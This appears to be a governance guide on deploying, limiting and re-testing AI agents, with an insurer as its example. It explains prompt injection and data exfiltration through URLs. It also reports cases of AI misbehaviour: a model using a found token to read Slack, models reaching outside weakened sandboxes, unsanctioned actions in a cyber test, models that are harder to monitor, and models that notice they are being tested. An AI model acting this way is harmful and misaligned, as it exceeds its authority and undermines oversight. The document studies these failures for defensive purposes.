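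The scopes measure how independently an agent acts, not how much damage it could do. The insurer's coding agent is in scope 3 because a programmer starts it and it then edits files by itself. The claims agent arguably belongs in scope 4 because it starts work whenever an email arrives, without an employee asking. Yet a daily cap limits the claims agent's losses to 5,000 euros, while a coding agent with the wrong key could destroy a database. An organisation that uses the scopes should also consider its estimate of each agent's blast radius.

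### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is concerned with a single danger, prompt injection. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse such attacks, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes inputs that the organisation cannot trust.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

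An agent that needs all three should not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check. The rule builds on what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, text from an attacker and a way to send messages.

Organisations can choose which property to remove. In Meta's example of a travel assistant, the agent reads the open web and has access to the customer's private details, so Meta restricts its actions. A person confirms each booking, and the agent cannot visit web addresses it has composed itself. The second restriction matters because an agent could leak private data by putting it in an address and opening the page.

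The insurer's drafting assistant passes the test because it can't send anything, but the claims agent fails because it has all three properties. Under the rule, an employee would have to approve the agent's payments unless the insurer found another reliable check.

The insurer could also divide the work between two sessions. The first would read the email, with no access to customers' files, and fill in a form that accepts only a claim number, a date, an amount and a category from a fixed list. A new session would then receive the form, open the file and make the payment without seeing the email. A customer could still lie about the amount, but the form would have no field that could hold a hidden instruction. The second session would also miss any useful information the form leaves out, such as an explanation of why the repair cost more than usual.

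Meta doesn't present the rule as complete protection. The rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and it can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. No outsider tricked the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, so a coding agent that read only trusted material could have satisfied the rule and still done the same. The Rule of Two is a good test for agents that read strangers' text, but it is little help in deciding how far to trust agents that don't.

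### The six agencies and OWASP on autonomy

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners covers all these dangers and is stricter than Amazon or Meta. CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency, announced it on 1 May on behalf of six agencies, two American and the others from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They recommend introducing agents in phases, with limited access at first, and reducing that access if something goes wrong. They also say agents should never be able to change their own privileges. Until security methods mature, the agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

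OWASP's list of risks for agents introduces a similar principle for autonomy, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. The principle, "least agency", means that an agent should get only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than limiting permissions, because the claims agent, for example, might need permission to pay but not the freedom to decide when.

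The agencies' guidance lists dozens of practices but doesn't rank them by how much harm they prevent or what they cost. A small organisation could spend a year on cryptographic proof of each agent's identity and still have no spending cap. For the insurer's claims agent, the cap and the narrow credentials should come first, because both are fairly cheap and still work even when the model has been tricked.

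### What task-based permissions cost

Even a narrow credential usually covers everything an agent's role might need. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) proposes choosing permissions afresh for each task. The agent would get a permission only if the user's department is allowed it, a separate model predicts that the task requires it, and adding it would not create a forbidden combination of permissions. For example, an engineer's agent asked to summarise one internal page would receive one of 13 tools.

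Noyan tested the data for training such a system, not the system itself. A language model that was not given the list of 15 permissions wrote 600 requests that staff in six departments of an invented software company might make. In a separate step, a model labelled each request with the permissions it needed. A human reviewer independently labelled 60 of the requests and then settled the disagreements with the model's labels. By that standard, the model's labels were exactly right for 85% of those 60 requests. They included only 0.2% of the permissions that the requests did not need, but omitted 4.4% of the permissions that they did need.

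If a system in real use did equally well, about one request in seven would start with a wrong permission, usually a missing one. A missing permission is the safer error, but an employee whose task fails may ask for broader access or use a different tool. The result also depends on one reviewer, who judged their own disagreements with the model.

Noyan's findings about the ceilings are more useful. The first run produced 46 cases in which a request for plausible work needed a permission that the department's ceiling excluded. Engineers, for example, needed to read emails from outside the company. Noyan made three changes that widened the ceilings and two that clarified the policy, then generated the requests again. Only three violations remained. These results suggest that a policy written without looking at people's work will block some of that work, and that testing the policy with invented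 requests is an easy way to find out in advance. They are not evidence that the limits stop attacks, since no agent ran and most of the changes gave agents more access.

Noyan also describes an observe-only mode, in which the agent keeps all its role's permissions while software records each action that stricter rules would have blocked. The insurer could run this mode for a month and count the genuine tasks the rules would have blocked before enforcing them. The agent would be no safer during that month, so the mode suits the coding agent on an isolated machine better than the claims agent.

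Of the 35 developers interviewed at IBM, 22 mentioned the extra engineering work that controls require, which continues after launch because teams have to update the controls as attacks change. Twelve described a trade-off between controls and the agent's performance, and six mentioned the expense or delay of extra computing. One said of an agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". These are the impressions of developers at one company, all of whom had worked on such risks, so they show which drawbacks people notice but not how large those drawbacks are.

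Some of the developers reduced the risk by making their products less like agents. One team replaced an agent's free choice of steps with a fixed workflow. The workflow is less flexible, but it may be an improvement for routine work. The six agencies also advise organisations to consider simpler solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks that have little value.

### When an agent has too little access

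Tight limits can cause mistakes as well as prevent them. Suppose the insurer lets the claims agent open only the current claim, to protect customers' privacy. The agent cannot see that the same customer claimed for the same broken window in March, so it pays a second time. An employee would probably ask for the customer's history, but a model may not detect that anything is missing. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that language models tend to fill in missing information with plausible answers, and that agents often don't make clear when they have done so. The agencies recommend giving agents relevant information to reduce such errors, but this can conflict with their advice to keep access to a minimum.

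Limits on an agent's access can harm its judgement, but mostly when they restrict reading. An agent rarely needs to be able to delete a record to understand it, so tight limits on writing should do little harm. For reading, a narrower tool can sometimes give the agent the fact it needs without showing it the whole file. The insurer could give the agent a tool that returns only yes or no when asked whether a customer has claimed for the same item in the past three years. An attacker who took over the agent would learn very little from the tool.

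The agent also needs a permitted way to give up. AWS recommends that when an agent reaches the limit of its authority or confidence, it should pass the case to a person and explain what it has tried, why it is uncertain and what it would do next. The person can then decide without repeating the investigation.

Neither Noyan nor Lee and colleagues counted the wrong decisions that agents make for lack of access, but the insurer can measure this with the 300 past claims it already has for testing. It could run them once with full access to customers' histories and once with access to the current claim only. If the number of wrong decisions rose from 6 to 15, the tighter limit would cause about three extra mistakes per 100 claims, or three a day if the insurer handles 100 claims a day. The head of claims could then weigh those mistakes against the number of files that an attacker could no longer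 reach.

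## When does a newly released model need new guardrails?

The insurer used its 300 test claims to test one version of Model A, dated 14 September 2026. Suppose the developer releases another version on 1 December that is faster, cheaper and better at reading invoices, and the head of claims wants to use it before Christmas. The claims agent's instructions, tools and permissions would stay the same, but the earlier results would not show whether the existing guardrails are adequate for the new version.

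A new model needs new guardrails if it can get past the present ones, or if it more often makes a mistake that they don't catch. An organisation can't tell whether either is true from a higher version number alone.

### Better in some ways, worse in others

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. OpenAI removed the last turn of each conversation and had both models generate a new one, while software simulated their tools' responses. A monitor then rated any misconduct from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or switching off a monitoring system.

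Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, about half of Sol's 73, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. In one case, a user asked it to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read the company's Slack messages. For the insurer's coding agent, this may matter more than the overall improvement, because the agent can use any key it finds on a programmer's computer.

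OpenAI warned at Astra's release that it is also harder to monitor than Sol, because its chain of thought is less likely to reveal misconduct. If an organisation's guardrail is a second model that reads the agent's reasoning, switching from Sol to Astra would weaken it. A guardrail that checks the agent's actions, for example by verifying the account number on a payment, would be weakened much less. The system card says monitors could catch many severe and destructive actions without seeing the reasoning, but might mistake subtle sabotage for an honest error.

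The same card shows that a guardrail can help one model much more than another. OpenAI tested both models in simulated workplace software, with deliberately ambiguous instructions. A written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% of the relevant tests, and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. The policy made no real difference to how often Astra leaked data (4.3% without it, 4.5% with it). The tests were designed to provoke mistakes, so these rates are weak evidence of how often either model would go wrong in an ordinary office.

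Anthropic's models have also changed quickly. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help it finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier ones. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5, released in June, used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Opus 5.5 in September and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 in November. That is a very large improvement, but a model that still reaches outside a weakened sandbox in a fifth of cases needs a secure one.

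Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test and improved in long conversations about biological weapons. It got worse in long conversations about tracking people and about influence operations. As an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, although Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards that customers get.

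### How often do updates go wrong?

When an update breaks something that used to work, programmers call it a regression. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI later said that its tests and user trials had looked good. But none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery, and it had released the update even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

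Companies that put models into their own software have similar trouble. In October 2026 the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. According to *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026), 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working system during the past year while keeping the rest of the application. Of these, 55% said the new model did as well as the old one or better. The other 45% either had to rework the application because performance dropped or went back to the old model.

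Only 13% of those who had swapped models found it almost as easy as changing a setting. For 70% it took at least a few weeks of extra engineering work, and for 36% it took more than a month. The survey relied on employees' memories and had no question about which parts of the application had failed. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that the insurer could switch models in the week before Christmas.

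Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of the software company Box, told Marshall that engineers shape their software around the model they start with, and that the next model may act differently. He says executives are often wrong to assume that a newer model will give better results. Box now tests each model together with its harness, the code that gives the model its instructions and controls its tools. PayPal has cut back on fine-tuning, partly because it has to repeat the work for every new model.

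### Changes that should trigger a review

A new version is the most obvious reason for a review, but several others are easier to miss. Each makes a different part of the old approval doubtful, so the insurer doesn't have to repeat the whole review each time.

| Change | What may no longer be true | The insurer's first step |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any of the test results | Go through the whole procedure below before adopting it |
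| Moved alias | The same, but the new model is already at work | Return to a fixed version, then go through the procedure |
| Higher safety classification | That the technical limits can contain the model | Have security testers attack the limits again |
| Changed safeguards or terms | Which requests get an answer, from which model, and who keeps the text | Count blocked requests in the tests and reread the contract |
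| New tool | That the agent's permissions are safe in combination | Work out what the new tool makes possible with the old ones |
| Longer unattended work | The estimate of damage before anyone notices | Recalculate it and add a point where the agent must stop |
| Incident elsewhere | That this kind of failure is unlikely | Check whether the same conditions exist here |

A new model may block more or fewer requests than its predecessor. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic considers its safeguards just as strong. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily set a wider margin of safety against attempts to get round its cybersecurity filters while it worked on reducing false alarms. An organisation that moved to Opus 5.5 could therefore see more of its harmless requests blocked, even if the model did the work better.

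Longer unattended work is easy to overlook because nothing about the model or its permissions has to change. Suppose the coding agent makes a serious mistake on one step in 1,000. A 20-step job would have a 2% chance of including at least one. If the programmers started leaving the agent to run 500-step jobs overnight with nobody watching, the chance would be 39%.

Incidents elsewhere can reveal failures that the insurer would never have tested for. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the safeguards that come with Fable were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The insurer's claims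 agent could not do this because it has no command line, but the coding agent does have one, so somebody at the insurer should check whether it can reach the open internet and whether it needs to.

Such incidents have also changed developers' judgements. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models because disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI tightened the controls on its own tests and built a new test around the kind of hacking exercise that had led to the incident.

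### Read the system card for differences

A review should start with the new model's system card, because an hour's reading can show what to test. The insurer needs to know how the model differs from its present one in tests that resemble claims handling or coding, not how good it is in general. For the claims agent, the relevant tests cover prompt injection, unauthorised payments and honest reporting.

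The comparison should use scores from a single card wherever possible. OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because it changes the test questions, the grading and its policies over time. An increase from 96% in one card to 98% in the next may reflect an easier test. Readers should also check whether the developer tested the model with its usual safeguards, since many figures are for the model without them.

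Cards can also change after publication. OpenAI revised Astra's card on 9, 22 and 29 September. The changes included corrected scores on a health test that OpenAI had set up wrongly and a fuller explanation of what the alignment tests could not establish. The inventory entry should therefore give the date of the version the insurer read.

Moving from Sol to Astra looks like an improvement on prompt injection. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks against the models and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% of the time against Astra with its safeguards on. The credential searches look bad. The coding agent could be tested for this by putting a fake key where it could find it and checking whether it uses the key. The reading should end with a short list of such tests.

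### Repeat the deployment's own tests

Next, the insurer should run the same 300 claims through both versions, with the same instructions and tools. Comparing totals is not enough. Suppose the September version gets nine claims wrong and the December version six. The new version looks a third better, but a claim-by-claim comparison might show this:

| | December version right | December version wrong |
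|---|---|---|
| September version right | 287 | 4 |
| September version wrong | 7 | 2 |

The new version corrected seven mistakes and made four new ones. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven more than half the time, so this result is very weak evidence that the new version is better. The four new mistakes are still worth examining, because if all four are claims for water damage, the insurer has found a specific weakness that the better total would have hidden. Jarmak also recommends comparing outcomes item by item, which is more precise because both versions are tested on the same easy and difficult claims.

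A model can also answer the same claim differently on different runs, so a correct answer on one run may be luck. The insurer could run a smaller set of difficult claims five times each. Jarmak notes that such repeated trials can measure whether the agent is right at least once or whether it is right every time. If the agent gets a claim right on 90% of runs, the chance that at least one of five runs is right is over 99.9%, while the chance that all five are right is 59%. The first measure would suit a coding agent whose failed attempts the insurer can detect and discard, but the claims agent gets only one attempt at each payment, so it needs to be right every time.

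If the programmers rewrite the instructions to suit the December version, both the model and the instructions have changed. They should then test the old and new instructions with that version so they can tell which change caused a mistake.

### What does a clean result prove?

Suppose the December version handles all 300 claims without a serious failure, such as paying the wrong person. If its true failure rate is *p* and the claims are independent, the chance of a completely clean result is:

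(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

A model that fails on 1% of claims would still pass a test of 300 claims without any failures about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). At the usual 95% confidence level, a clean run of 300 therefore excludes only failure rates above about 1%.

The highest failure rate that *n* clean trials cannot exclude is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3 divided by *n*. To exclude a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the insurer would need about 30,000 clean trials.

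The claims agent can make up to 60 payments an hour, or 480 in an eight-hour day. At that speed, the results would mean the following:

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not excluded | Wrong payments in a day of 480 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 14 |
| 300 | 1% | About 5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every two days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | One every 21 days |

Only about 100 claims arrive on an ordinary day, so a 1% failure rate would mean one wrong payment a day. The true rate could be much lower, since the test gives only an upper limit. One failure in the 300 trials would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

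The insurer cannot realistically run 30,000 trials. At three minutes per result, checking them would take an employee 1,500 hours. Collecting 30,000 new claims at 100 a day would take 300 working days, and the developer would probably have released several more versions by then. Testing can show that a model is good enough to try, but other guardrails have to deal with the rare failures. A check that the account number matches the customer's file works from the first failure, and a daily cap limits the loss however fast the model acts.

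The insurer still needs the developer's tests because 300 coding tasks are too few to compare the two models' safety. At the rates in OpenAI's simulation, that many tasks would produce on average 0.4 serious flags for Sol and 0.2 for Astra, so the insurer would probably see none from either model.

All this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the real work. Running 30 claims ten times each does not give 300 independent trials, because a model that misreads a claim once will probably misread it again. Claims from last summer may include no frozen pipes. The figures are even less reliable for planted instructions, because an attacker has no reason to use an attack from the insurer's test set. Models also often suspect that they are being tested, and developers don't always report how this affects their behaviour, so a clean test is weaker evidence than the same number of clean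 cases in real work. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises this gap in reporting for Mythos 5.2.

### Test the limits again with the new model

A limit that contained the September version of a model may not contain the December version. The nightly program that tries to reach a blocked address shows the insurer that the firewall works, but it tries only the methods its programmer thought of, and a more capable model may find others. Before the coding agent gets the new version, security testers should run that version in a copy of the sandbox, with fake data and fake keys, and instruct it to escape.

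The insurer should also see what the new version does without being told. Following the useful pattern of the Siren test, it could give the agent a routine program repair, leave out a file it needs, and place that file in a folder that the rules forbid but the sandbox doesn't protect. It is a good sign if the agent stops and reports the missing file. If it takes the file instead, the insurer has learned that the new version will use gaps it finds in the sandbox.

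The Siren results also suggest some guardrails that are easy to add. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried telling the model what the sandbox was for and which rules applied, giving it a way to report weaknesses, and having software check its actions before they ran. Such measures reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. A reduction that large would take a model from doing so in a third of cases to a little over 1%.

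The UK AI Security Institute found a similar effect with Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it misbehaved in 2 of 500. A clear instruction is therefore worth including, but the two remaining runs are a reason to block the connection as well.

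Organisations should also review a new model's speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models produce text up to 30% faster than version 5.1, with an optional mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast. If the December version of Model A had a similar mode, the insurer would have to re-estimate the claims agent's worst two hours for each permission that has no cap.

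### Run it without power to act

The new version can then work on live claims without being able to affect them. The September version continues to handle each claim. The December version receives the same emails and may look up the same files, but the software only records its requests to make payments or send emails, and returns a fake confirmation. Every evening, an employee compares the two models' requests and reviews the claims where they differ.

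This costs more than testing on old claims, because the insurer pays for two models and for the employee's time. But it uses current claims, including kinds that nobody thought to put in the test set. Ten working days would produce about 1,000 claims. If the new version made no serious error on any of them, the highest failure rate the insurer couldn't rule out would fall to 0.3%.

One gap in the method is that the new version never receives the results of its own actions. If it asks a customer for a photograph, none arrives, and the rest of the conversation follows the other model's choices. OpenAI's simulation also had to invent the results of actions. When a judge model was shown the original and simulated work and asked to pick the real one, it picked Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time. A perfect imitation would be picked about 50% of the time, so the simulation was fairly realistic,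 but the judge could sometimes tell the difference.

The new version poses a privacy risk even when it has no power to act, because it reads real customers' files from the first day. So the insurer must settle the retention terms before the model starts running.

### Start small, then widen or roll back

After that, the new version can handle a small share of claims by itself. At 5%, it would get about five a day and could pay out at most 2,500 euros. The insurer should choose the claims at random, since a team eager to switch may otherwise pick easy ones. Each claim should stay with one version until it closes, or the customer may receive contradictory letters.

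Such a small release would probably reveal common faults but could miss rare ones. Over ten working days, the new version would handle about 50 claims. A fault that affects one claim in ten would almost certainly appear, but one that affects one in a hundred would have only a 39% chance. The main benefit is that the insurer finally sees what happens after the agent acts: whether payments arrive, whether customers understand the letters, and how many write back to complain.

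The insurer should write down in advance what would make it stop the change. The trigger might be a single payment to an account that isn't on the customer's file, or a set number of complaints or blocked requests. Otherwise, the people who spent six weeks on the change will have to judge it afterwards, and they will be inclined to let it continue.

To roll back, the insurer returns to the September version and the instructions that went with it. It has to keep both ready and check that the developer hasn't scheduled the old version for retirement. Rolling back doesn't reverse payments or emails that have already been sent, which is another reason to start with five claims a day.

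If all goes well, the share can rise to 20%, then 50%, then 100%. Permissions should widen separately, because a new version that writes good letters may still pay the wrong amounts. Jarmak recommends giving an agent more authority for one type of action at a time, without counting its record on one type as evidence for another.

Companies seem to be growing more cautious about relying on automated tests alone to approve changes to live systems. In VentureBeat's July survey, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they allowed some changes on this basis, without human review, or planned to within a year. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that this fell to 56% in August. Opinion rarely moves that far in a month, and some of the drop may come from a different mix of respondents.

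### Every release, or only when something changes?

New models come out too often for an organisation to review every release in full. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic released a new version of Fable about every eleven weeks, or about five a year. If a full review took 60 hours for the claims agent and 60 for the coding agent, five releases would take 600 hours, which is about a third of one employee's working year, for one supplier. People who have to complete that many reviews will probably start to copy the last one.

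With review by trigger, a new release doesn't require a full review of a deployment that stays on a fixed version. Someone spends two hours reading the new system card and decides whether the new version is worth adopting. If the insurer adopts two new versions a year, it spends 240 hours on full reviews and 10 hours reading system cards. The drafting assistant needs much less review in either case, because an employee reads every letter.

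This saving depends on the triggers working. If a supplier changes the model inside its product without saying so, no review is triggered. Small changes can also add up. A new tool in January, a longer working day in February and a rewritten prompt in March may each seem too minor for a full review. To catch these accumulated changes, the insurer can compare each deployment with the last configuration it fully tested, rather than with last month's. It can also run 20 fixed claims through the live agent every night. A sudden change in the answers would suggest that the model had changed, even if the supplier had not announced it. The quarterly review would catch some of the changes that these checks miss.

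The two hours of reading are worthwhile even if the insurer does not plan to switch models, because attackers use new models too. Pogorelec reports that in a test with 1,829 published software flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, but other developers' models may catch up. If attackers can find flaws faster, the insurer has to repair its own software faster, including the gateway and the payment system that limit its agents.

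Leaving a working system alone can also be sensible for a while if the work is stable and the results are good. Sudhanshu Bist, who runs platform engineering at the freelance marketplace Upwork, told Marshall that in a live system he would "probably stick to the existing model". But *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026) lists changing models among the challenges that IT leaders expect in 2027, and a company that postpones every model change will eventually have to deal with several at once.

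Keeping an old model also means keeping its faults. A company that kept Mythos 5 because it was already approved would have a model about twelve times as likely as Mythos 5.2 to use out-of-bounds resources in a weakened sandbox. One that kept Sol would have a model about three times as likely as Astra to follow a planted instruction within 15 attempts. The developer will also eventually retire the old version, so the company would have to switch on the developer's schedule.

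For most organisations, review by trigger is therefore the better policy, provided that they set a date for reconsidering each old version. However, a deployment where one mistake could do irreversible harm that no outside limit could stop should get a full review after even a small change, and its owner might ask whether it should be running at all.

### Keep, tighten, loosen or refuse

A review should end in one of four decisions, and it can reach a different one for each deployment. The insurer's decisions on the December version might be as follows:

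- Keep the guardrails. The drafting assistant writes slightly better letters than before and still has no tools. Its owner enters the new version in the inventory and changes nothing else.
- Tighten them. The claims agent made four new mistakes on water damage, so claims of that kind go to an employee until a later test shows that the problem has gone. The coding agent used the fake key that the testers had planted. It may have the new version only after the programmers have removed every real key from its machine.
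- Loosen them. Under the September version, software held back any claim with a handwritten invoice, because that version often misread the amounts. The December version read all 300 handwritten invoices in a special test correctly, so the insurer stops holding back those of up to 100 euros. It does this last, after the new version has handled ordinary claims for a month. A wrong decision to loosen can cost money before anyone notices, while a wrong decision to tighten mostly causes delay.
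- Refuse the new version. If it had paid claims to accounts that weren't on the customers' files, the insurer would have kept the September version, recorded the reason and set a date to test the next release. It would also have checked when the September version retires. If that date came before a better version did, Model B would write the letters and employees would make the payments.

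## Who decides, and which rules require a review?

The head of claims owns the claims agent, and so would judge whether the four new mistakes in the December version matter, but also wants that version in service before Christmas. Few people judge well when they are hoping for a particular answer, so the insurer should divide the decision among several people. Some laws also require a review.

### Owners, reviewers and challengers

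The owner answers for what a deployment does and proposes changes to it. The owner should be someone who runs the work, like the head of claims, because a programmer can't decide how long customers should wait for their money. For a deployment in the High tier, the security team checks whether the technical limits hold, and a lawyer or privacy officer checks the contract, the data terms and the legal duties. Each can refuse approval on their own subject. If a reviewer hasn't answered within a set number of days, the request should go to their manager. Approving it automatically would reward owners for asking when reviewers are busy.

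None of these reviewers has to check whether the agent does its job well enough. Banks assign that check to an independent challenger. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines "effective challenge" as critical analysis by people with the necessary expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get changes made. An analyst from another department may have the expertise and independence but lacks the influence if the head of claims can ignore the result. For the December version, the challenger would ask who chose the 300 test claims, recheck a sample of the answers, and decide whether sending water damage claims to an employee is enough.

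A small organisation can borrow a reviewer from another department or pay an outsider. The Federal Reserve considers the rigour of a validation more important than the reviewers' place in the organisation. Internal auditors separately check that the reviews happen and work, but they generally don't repeat the tests.

More people should be able to stop an agent than to start one. At the insurer, any claims supervisor on duty could withdraw the payment credential without approval, but restarting the agent would need approval from both the owner and the security team. Stopping the agent by mistake adds about 17 hours of manual work a day, whereas failing to stop it when necessary could cost 5,000 euros a day and leak thousands of customers' files. The insurer should therefore never penalise anyone for stopping the agent in good faith.

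Governments publish more than companies do about who approves AI systems. Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department's most senior official must approve a system at impact level 3, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve one at level 4. In the United States, OMB requires each large federal agency to have a chief AI officer and a governance board chaired by the agency's second-in-command. The insurer doesn't need these committees for two High-tier agents, but it can follow the Canadian principle of requiring more senior approval for systems that could do more harm.

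### Exceptions, and what the board sees

Suppose that after a hailstorm the head of claims asks to raise the daily payment cap from 5,000 to 20,000 euros. The owner shouldn't grant this exception, because the owner benefits from it. The head of security could grant it for two weeks, and a longer exception could go to the executive in charge of risk. The record should give the reason, the end date and any extra protection in the meantime, such as an employee checking 50 payments a day. If the end date is set in the payment system, the cap will return to 5,000 euros automatically.

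The two-week period is a matter of judgement, and there is little evidence for any particular length. A second request to renew suggests that the ordinary limit is wrong and needs a full review. Some limits should have no exceptions, such as the claims agent's rule against paying into an account that isn't on the customer's file.

The Federal Reserve describes a similar exception for banks that urgently need a model before anyone has validated it. The bank should consider the model's limitations, tell the people who will rely on it, and restrict its use or watch it more closely. US federal agencies have a stricter procedure for high-impact AI. The chief AI officer can waive a required practice for a specific use, but must first determine in writing that the practice would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical work. The agency must report the waiver to OMB.

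A board can't usefully approve each deployment, but it can decide how much the company is willing to lose and check whether its limits are working. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of advice to American bank examiners, lists what internal reports might include, such as owners, significant changes, exceptions, incidents and payments to put customers right. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI.) The insurer's board might get a page like this every quarter:

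- Agents in the High tier: two, with the name of each owner.
- The most the claims agent can pay out in a day: 5,000 euros, or 20,000 until the hailstorm exception ends.
- Exceptions still in use after their end date: none.
- Time taken to stop the claims agent in the last practice: ten minutes.
- Planted false claims that the reviewing employee caught: 12 of 20.
- Work that would stop if Model A disappeared: payments, until employees took over.

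The fifth line should worry the directors. An employee who misses eight of 20 obvious faults is a weak safeguard, and the directors could not have learned this from a report containing only the statement "a person reviews large claims".

### How American banks came to review models

Banks have long reviewed models, because they used statistical ones to measure risk and approve loans well before language models existed. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, blames the losses of 2008 partly on models that underestimated how markets would move together, and on a lack of independent people to question them. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. They asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, to have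 each model validated by people independent of its development, and to subject it to effective challenge.

SR 11-7 was officially only guidance, but it carried more weight in practice. According to the same article, GAO concluded that it was a rule under the law that lets Congress review agencies' rules. In 2025 the OCC told small banks that the guidance did not require them to validate their models every year, which suggests that some people had read it as requiring this.

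The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) and the Federal Reserve's letter SR 26-2 contain the new guidance, which keeps the inventory, validation and effective challenge. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a formula that scores loan applicants but not an agent that reads the applications and emails the applicants.

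The agencies also say that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they won't criticise a bank for departing from it. According to two footnotes in the Federal Reserve's text, however, supervisors can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor management of model risk. A bank's own risk management should also determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover.

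In the same bulletin, the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Such a request gathers comments and imposes no new rules (The Daily Record, 2026). On 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consulting firm CRA, still described the request as planned, and there was no sign by early December that the agencies had issued it.

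*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three American regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems and whether they used Chinese technology. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks and that their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for examiners in September.

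On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that does cover agents. It suggests that banks could apply stronger controls where an agent's failure could have more serious consequences. Banks may classify uses by those consequences, by how much agency they give the system and by how closely people oversee it, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. The insurer's press office and regional office would fit that example well.

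Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Morrison Foerster points out that banks can still use it to learn what examiners may consider. A sensible bank will probably prepare answers to its questions.

### The British approach

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, chose a broader definition. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which took effect in May 2024, count methods with qualitative outputs as models. That seems to include language models, and the PRA made no exception for generative AI. The principles cover the identification and classification of models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to reduce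 the remaining risk. The PRA also expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for its whole system for managing model risk.

The principles apply only to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, which excludes many smaller banks. The PRA wrote them before agents were common, and British banks still have to work out for themselves what validating an agent involves. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are now also pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, because rapid advances in AI could disrupt markets sooner than they had feared.

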